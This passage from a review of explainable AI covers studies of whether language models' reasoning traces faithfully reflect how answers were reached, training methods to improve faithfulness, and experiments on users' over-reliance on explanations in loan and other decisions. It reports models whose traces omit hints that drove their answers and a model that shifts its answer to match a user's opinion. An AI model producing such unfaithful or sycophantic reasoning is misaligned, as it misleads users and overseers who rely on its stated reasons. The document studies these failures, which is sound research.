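Barez and colleagues want a model's account to describe correctly how the model reached its answer. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the steps must include every important cause. They also look for sound reasoning, though less strictly, because a faithful account of a bad argument will contain the bad argument. Besides traces that omit a hint, they describe traces with errors that the model silently corrects. For example, a trace might give a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. A careful reader can notice this from the text alone, but a memorised shortcut is much harder to notice because the written steps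 may be consistent.

Their evidence shows that such failures occur in many models and that readers often cannot detect them. Many of the examples come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they do not show how often an ordinary explanation would mislead an ordinary user. The 18-model study used everyday cases and found that explanations usually give some information about how a model will behave. Those explanations may still not describe the process behind the answer, because a description of the wrong process can also lead to accurate predictions.

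Which of these matters depends on the user. If A wants to know whether paying off the debt would help, an explanation that leads to the right prediction is good enough, though running the model on the altered case would be safer. If A suspects that the bank considered something it shouldn't have, such as the manager's note, the explanation has to be complete. An average gain doesn't show that it is, because an explanation can omit the note's influence and still get a perfect score if none of the test cases contains such a note. The researchers warn that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety is critical.

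Barez and colleagues answer several defences of reasoning text, including the claim that a reasonable explanation can be valuable even if the model reached its answer another way. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from a similar patient in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine, which a doctor could check. Barez and colleagues accept that this can be useful but warn that it may hide systematic errors. The doctor could confirm that the diagnosis is defensible without learning whether the model will be right about the next patient.

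A stronger defence is that a language model cannot solve difficult problems without writing the steps down, so the trace must be part of the calculation for those problems. Du and colleagues' results offer some support. Almost every response to the hardest mathematics problems had at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while fewer responses to easier problems did. Barez and colleagues agree that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. This is not reassuring for loan applicants, because a decision based on three yes/no facts is easy for a language model, which may not need its trace to make it.

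Barez and colleagues argue that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas people often accept a model's trace without any check. This is their answer to the objection that humans rationalise too, so it is unfair to expect more of a machine. They examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on reasoning traces, using GPT-4o to classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting what the model really did.

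They recommend continuing to use traces to communicate, but testing them before calling them explanations and publishing the results. The arguments in favour of traces do not contradict this.

### Training models to give better accounts

If a model's accounts leave out what influenced its answers, developers can try to train it to include those influences. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning traces that let a second model predict its answer to an altered question. In the main version, the altered question removes a hint that the original contained. When the second model predicts wrongly from a trace, the first model rewrites the trace to state the hint's influence, and training then favours the rewritten trace over the original. The reward also discourages the model from attributing its answer to a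 hint that made no difference.

For the model gpt-oss-120b, a score that balances missed influences against false alarms rose by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the share of real influences that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply instructing a model to be faithful helped much less. The improvement also held for hints and subjects not included in the training.

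In one example, a user asked about a woman who ate the doughnut her husband was saving, and included the opinion that it was no big deal. Before training, the model's trace reached the same conclusion without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, the trace contained an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, followed by a statement that the model would change its answer to match the user's view. The answer was no better, but a reader could now see that it followed the user's opinion. The training checks only whether the trace predicts the model's behaviour, so it cannot guarantee that the model weighed the arguments in that order.

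With ordinary altered questions instead of hints, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers, not better traces. Hase and Potts saw no benefit on ordinary questions from training on hints, or the reverse. Hints *against* an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, were also difficult. One large model's score rose from 53% to 57% on these, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option. A bank that trained its model to disclose a manager's recommendation could not assume that the model would also disclose a manager's warning.

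During training, a language model can learn to produce its answer directly from the question, without using the trace. Jia and colleagues discourage this by changing the training updates, which requires no second model. In one version, only the words of the trace contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights.

They used the new method to train one model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to the test questions. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training. Mentions of the hint in the traces became rarer as ordinary training went on, but not under the new method. That is encouraging, because the model had never practised disclosing hints. But users would still receive wrong answers and have to read the trace to find out why.

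Neither result shows that a model has become more faithful in general. Sun and colleagues tested for this by training three small models on one faithfulness measure at a time and then scoring them on the others. For each question, they generated several traces and trained the model to prefer the one that scored best on that measure.

| Trained on | Measured on | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
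| one trace-editing test | a different trace-editing test | 96 of 144 |
| a trace-editing test | forgetting the knowledge behind a step | 40 of 48 |
| forgetting the knowledge behind a step | trace-editing and related tests | 47 of 55 |

If training on one measure had no effect on another, about half the combinations should improve by chance. When both measures were trace-editing tests, two-thirds improved, which is a fairly weak connection for tests that supposedly measure the same thing. This may be partly because different behaviour scores well on different tests. A model that responds strongly to any change in its trace will do well when researchers insert a mistake and badly when they only reword a sentence.

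Training on the forgetting test carried over more reliably, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better target. But the improvements could be small. Training on trace-editing tests raised the forgetting score by no more than 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who claims that a model's explanations have become more faithful should say which test improved, by how much, and how the other scores changed.

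## Testing whether users understand and decide better

A faithful explanation may still not help its users. A bank's loan officer might read an accurate chart for every application and still make the same decisions as before. The officer might also accept more of the model's mistakes because the charts are convincing. To find out whether an explanation helps, a team has to watch people use it and establish what they would have done without it.

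### Measuring reliance

Suppose the bank takes 15 applications from before it used any model, so it knows who repaid. For each one, the officer sees a model's answer with an explanation and then decides. The model is right about 10 applicants and wrong about 5.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the model | 9 | 2 |
| Officer rejects its answer | 1 | 3 |

Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the officer follows, here 2 out of 5 (40%). Under-reliance is the share of the model's right answers that the officer rejects, here 1 out of 10 (10%). Appropriate reliance is the share of all cases in which the officer follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one, here 12 out of 15 (80%). When there are only two possible decisions, this is also the officer's accuracy, which is higher than the 67% the model would achieve alone.

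A study should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because overall accuracy depends on how often the system errs. Suppose a more persuasive explanation makes the officer follow all the right answers and four of the five wrong ones. Over-reliance doubles to 80% and accuracy falls to 73%. If the model had been wrong in only one of the 15 cases, the same change in the officer's habits would have raised expected accuracy from 88% to 95%, even though the officer had become worse at catching errors.

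These figures do not show whether the model changed the officer's mind. The officer might have made the same two mistakes alone. Some studies therefore ask for a decision before showing the system's answer, and then calculate two more shares:

- When the person starts out wrong and the system is right, how often do they switch?
- When the person starts out right and the system is wrong, how often do they keep their own answer?

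Suppose the officer at first disagrees with four of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, then switches to three of those right answers and one of those wrong ones. The officer has accepted 75% of the right answers and rejected 75% of the wrong ones in these cases. The officer follows two wrong answers in total, but only one of them replaces a correct decision.

### Designing the study

A sound study of the officer's charts could follow these steps:

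1. Recruit loan officers, or people in a similar position, and give them realistic applications.
2. Assign them at random to four groups. One works alone, one sees the model's answer, one sees the answer with a placebo explanation, and one sees the answer with the real explanation.
3. Include enough cases in which the model is wrong, without revealing which they are.
4. Before recruiting, calculate how many people the study needs and write down the main measure and the planned analysis.
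5. Test what people can do, and also ask what they think of the explanation.
6. Report how many people dropped out or had their data removed, and why.

A test of explanations needs a group that sees only the machine's answer, because otherwise any benefit could come from the answer rather than the explanation. Many studies lack a usable comparison. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) excluded 82 reports from its review because they had no control group.

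A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information. For applicant A, it might be "The model refused this application after comparing the applicant's details with its criteria." If users do as well with the placebo as with the real explanation, the content of the real explanation made no difference.

Each person should normally be in only one group. If everyone works first without explanations and then with them, practice may account for part of any improvement.

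The smaller the effect a team wants to detect, the more participants it needs. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give their experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Haag found that adding an explanation produced an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size would require about 1,900 people per group by the usual formula.

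Objective tests should match what the user needs to do. The officer needs to catch the model's errors. A test of simulatability, or how well someone can predict the system's output on new cases, is useful when the user needs to know how the system behaves in general. Good results on one of these tests do not guarantee good results on another.

### Does the explanation add anything to the answer?

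Haag's meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles, all using tasks with right and wrong answers. People who saw a system's answers with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who saw only the answers by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's scores were 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the answers rather than the explanations.

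Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Researchers often gave too little information on how they assigned people to groups, and often excluded more than 10% of participants from the analysis.

| Risk of bias | Number of studies | Gain from adding an explanation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
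| Low | 17 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

(The study counts cover both comparisons.) Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The gain did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The confidence interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could bring a modest benefit or real harm.

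The tasks also limit what the result means for applicants. Haag included only studies in which people classified cases, not ones in which they predicted what a model would do. Counterfactuals are supposed to show people how to get a different decision, which a classification task doesn't test.

#### An experiment with loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025) compared four kinds of explanation in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. The 288 participants, who had little experience of approving loans, each practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback. One group had no help from a model. A second saw the model's answer, its confidence and its accuracy in earlier tests (83%). The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: a SHAP bar chart, a rule from Anchors, three similar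 applicants or three counterfactuals.

The researchers expected the bar chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it did not. Neither the bar chart (p = 0.035) nor the counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met the preset threshold of 0.01, and no two groups differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. The paper's abstract says that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart. With about 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain as small as Haag's average.

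The results for individual applications are more worrying. On average across the eight applications, people who saw the model's answers followed 77% of the wrong ones and rejected 31% of the right ones. They decided correctly 52% of the time, but would have reached 62.5% by accepting every answer, since the model was right about five of the eight.

This was a hard test because the researchers deliberately included more errors than people would expect from the stated accuracy of 83%. People may over-rely less on a system that performs as advertised. But none of these explanations gave people in the experiment a dependable way to spot the errors.

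### Satisfied by a placebo

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebo explanations on 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetime. The best age depends on the person's lifespan, benefit level and marital status, and few participants knew much about the topic.

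All participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third saw nothing more, a third also saw a placebo explanation, and a third also saw an explanation with useful information about how the answer was reached. They then did ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

People who had seen real explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen placebos (p = 0.0025). Compared with people who had seen no explanation, they earned higher bonuses (p = 0.036), but the difference in errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Placebos had no significant effect on either measure.

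Yet people found the placebo explanations as satisfying as the real ones, so a team relying only on satisfaction ratings could not have told which explanations taught people something.

Placebo explanations can also affect trust and behaviour. Shymanski and colleagues cite two studies of this effect. In Eiband and colleagues' study of a system that recommended healthy choices, a placebo raised trust as much as a real explanation did. In Pias and colleagues' study, people agreed with a classifier much more often when it gave a placebo than when it gave no explanation. So if a real explanation makes people agree with a system more, its content may have little to do with the increase.

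### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues examined an assumption behind the faithfulness tests in earlier sections, that a more accurate explanation is better for the user. They used an invented AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes by whether a short stretch of each line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had similar bumps that had no bearing on the class, so people needed a heat map to find the right stretch.

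The 200 participants were in four groups. One group saw a heat map that covered exactly the right stretch. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could state the AI's rule |
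|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference in performance between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the fall between 85% and 70% was significant. Below 70%, people were already close to guessing, so their performance could hardly fall further. This suggests that explanations of this kind stop being useful below some level of overlap, though the study cannot establish exactly where that level lies. An overlap of 85% is also not equivalent to a score of 85% on another test of faithfulness.

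Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With a perfect heat map, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the AI, or may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words. When 70% or 55% of the heat map was in the right place, nobody predicted more than 15 answers correctly.

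Self-reported understanding fell much less. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heat maps. These ratings were somewhat related to accuracy only when the heat map was fully correct. In practice, users cannot tell whether an explanation is correct, so they don't know when to trust their sense of understanding.

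Every group saw a heat map, so the study doesn't show whether a poor heat map is worse than none. A poor one might contain too little information, or it might draw attention away from the part that matters.

### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They made a first decision alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their minds. One group saw only the answer. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options, and for one of them the chat also compared the model's reasoning with the facts the user had relied on. The last group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot questions in their own words.

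| Group | Accuracy | Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed options | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat that compared reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to give up a correct answer, and the GPT-4 chatbot had the largest effect. The explanations also made people more willing to accept correct advice, though the increase over seeing the answer alone was reliable only for the chat with fixed options. These effects largely cancelled out, so the differences in accuracy were not significant. No group matched the model's accuracy of 70%. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes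 for those who saw only the answer.

One reason is that an explanation usually supports the system's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose applicant A's missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. A faithful explanation would still give the bad record as the reason for refusal, and it would look as convincing as one for an applicant who really missed payments. To catch the error, the officer needs information that the model did not have.

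He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning that people believe they understand something better than they do. People who gave higher ratings to their own understanding, the usefulness of the explanations and their trust in the model also tended to over-rely on it more. This is only a correlation, but another result also supports their suspicion. When the researchers asked people which facts had mattered most to their decisions, the GPT-4 group's answers matched the model's SHAP rankings least well. That is an imperfect test of understanding, since SHAP rankings can be misleading.

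The placebo studies suggest a simpler cause. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. He and colleagues did not test a chatbot that talked fluently without explaining anything, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the conversation.

### Remedies for over-reliance

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the system's answer, because seeing it first can keep them from moving far from it. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance. But Cau and Spano, reviewing later work on deciding first, warn, citing several studies, that better results may come from people agreeing more with the system, even when it is wrong, rather than from more careful thought.

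Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment decided before seeing the model's answer, and explanations still made them much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Deciding first is evidently not enough to prevent this over-reliance. The experiment cannot show whether over-reliance would have been higher if people had seen the model's answer immediately, because no group did.

The chat that compared reasons was also meant to make people think harder. It referred back to the three facts each person had considered most important and showed how the model treated them. It did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary chat.

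A system can also show explanations only on request, so that people who open them are more likely to read them properly. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report that this did not significantly reduce over-reliance in an earlier study of job applications. Teaching people about a system's weaknesses seems more promising. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on the system's limitations reduced over-reliance.

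Showing the system's confidence can strongly affect which answers people follow, sometimes for the worse. In the experiment with 288 people, participants followed 79% of the wrong answers that came with high confidence and only 57% of the right answers that came with low confidence. The researchers had chosen the applications so that high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right. In ordinary use, a confidence score helps only if answers with high scores are right more often, and the bank should check this before displaying the score.

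Cau and Spano's paper on job and loan applications re-analysed cases in which a model was wrong and had low confidence. In these cases, explanations of the individual decision seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among those who do. The result rests on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041), so it is too weak to justify giving different people different explanations.

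### Pictures compared with logical reasons

A few studies compare pictures with rules directly. The clearest, *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated egg-cooking machine with six settings. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best settings, suggested slightly wrong values, and participants adjusted them to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. They had five attempts per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked.

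Each of the 213 participants cooked three eggs with only the suggested values, then three more with an explanation as well. For a third of them, the explanation was a bar chart showing which settings to change and how much each could affect the result. Another third saw a list of rules giving a range for each setting that needed changing, and the rest read the same ranges in sentences.

The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% without explanations to 54% with them. The three formats did not differ significantly in how often people succeeded (p = 0.47), how many attempts they needed, how well they felt they understood the machine or how hard they found the work.

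The improvement from 29% to 54% probably overstates how much the explanations helped, because people always saw them second, after they had practised. This does not affect the comparison between formats, since all three groups had the same practice. However, the explanations were closer to hints than to reasons for a decision, because they showed which settings to change, and the rules and sentences also gave the size of the change. They were also always accurate, so the study could not show whether one format makes bad advice easier to spot.

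The experiment with 288 people included a SHAP bar chart and Anchors rules for loan decisions, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. Cau and Spano's re-analysis combined those two groups with two from the study of job applications, where people saw an explanation of either the individual decision or the model as a whole. When the model was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with the bar chart or the individual explanation as with the rules or the explanation of the whole model. This is weak evidence for pictures, because the analysis mixes two different comparisons. The result also covers only cases when the model was right, so an explanation that merely encouraged people to agree with the model would have scored well.

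The earlier studies of bar charts, proof trees and argument maps had mixed results, and none compared a chart with a proven sufficient reason or minimal change set for the same decision. Anchors rules can have exceptions, and the egg-cooking rules were recommended ranges, so neither was a proven sufficient reason. For applicant B, a fair test would show one group the SHAP chart and another the sentence "You need a clean record, and also either sufficient income or low debt", then count how many people in each group could name a set of changes that would get the loan.
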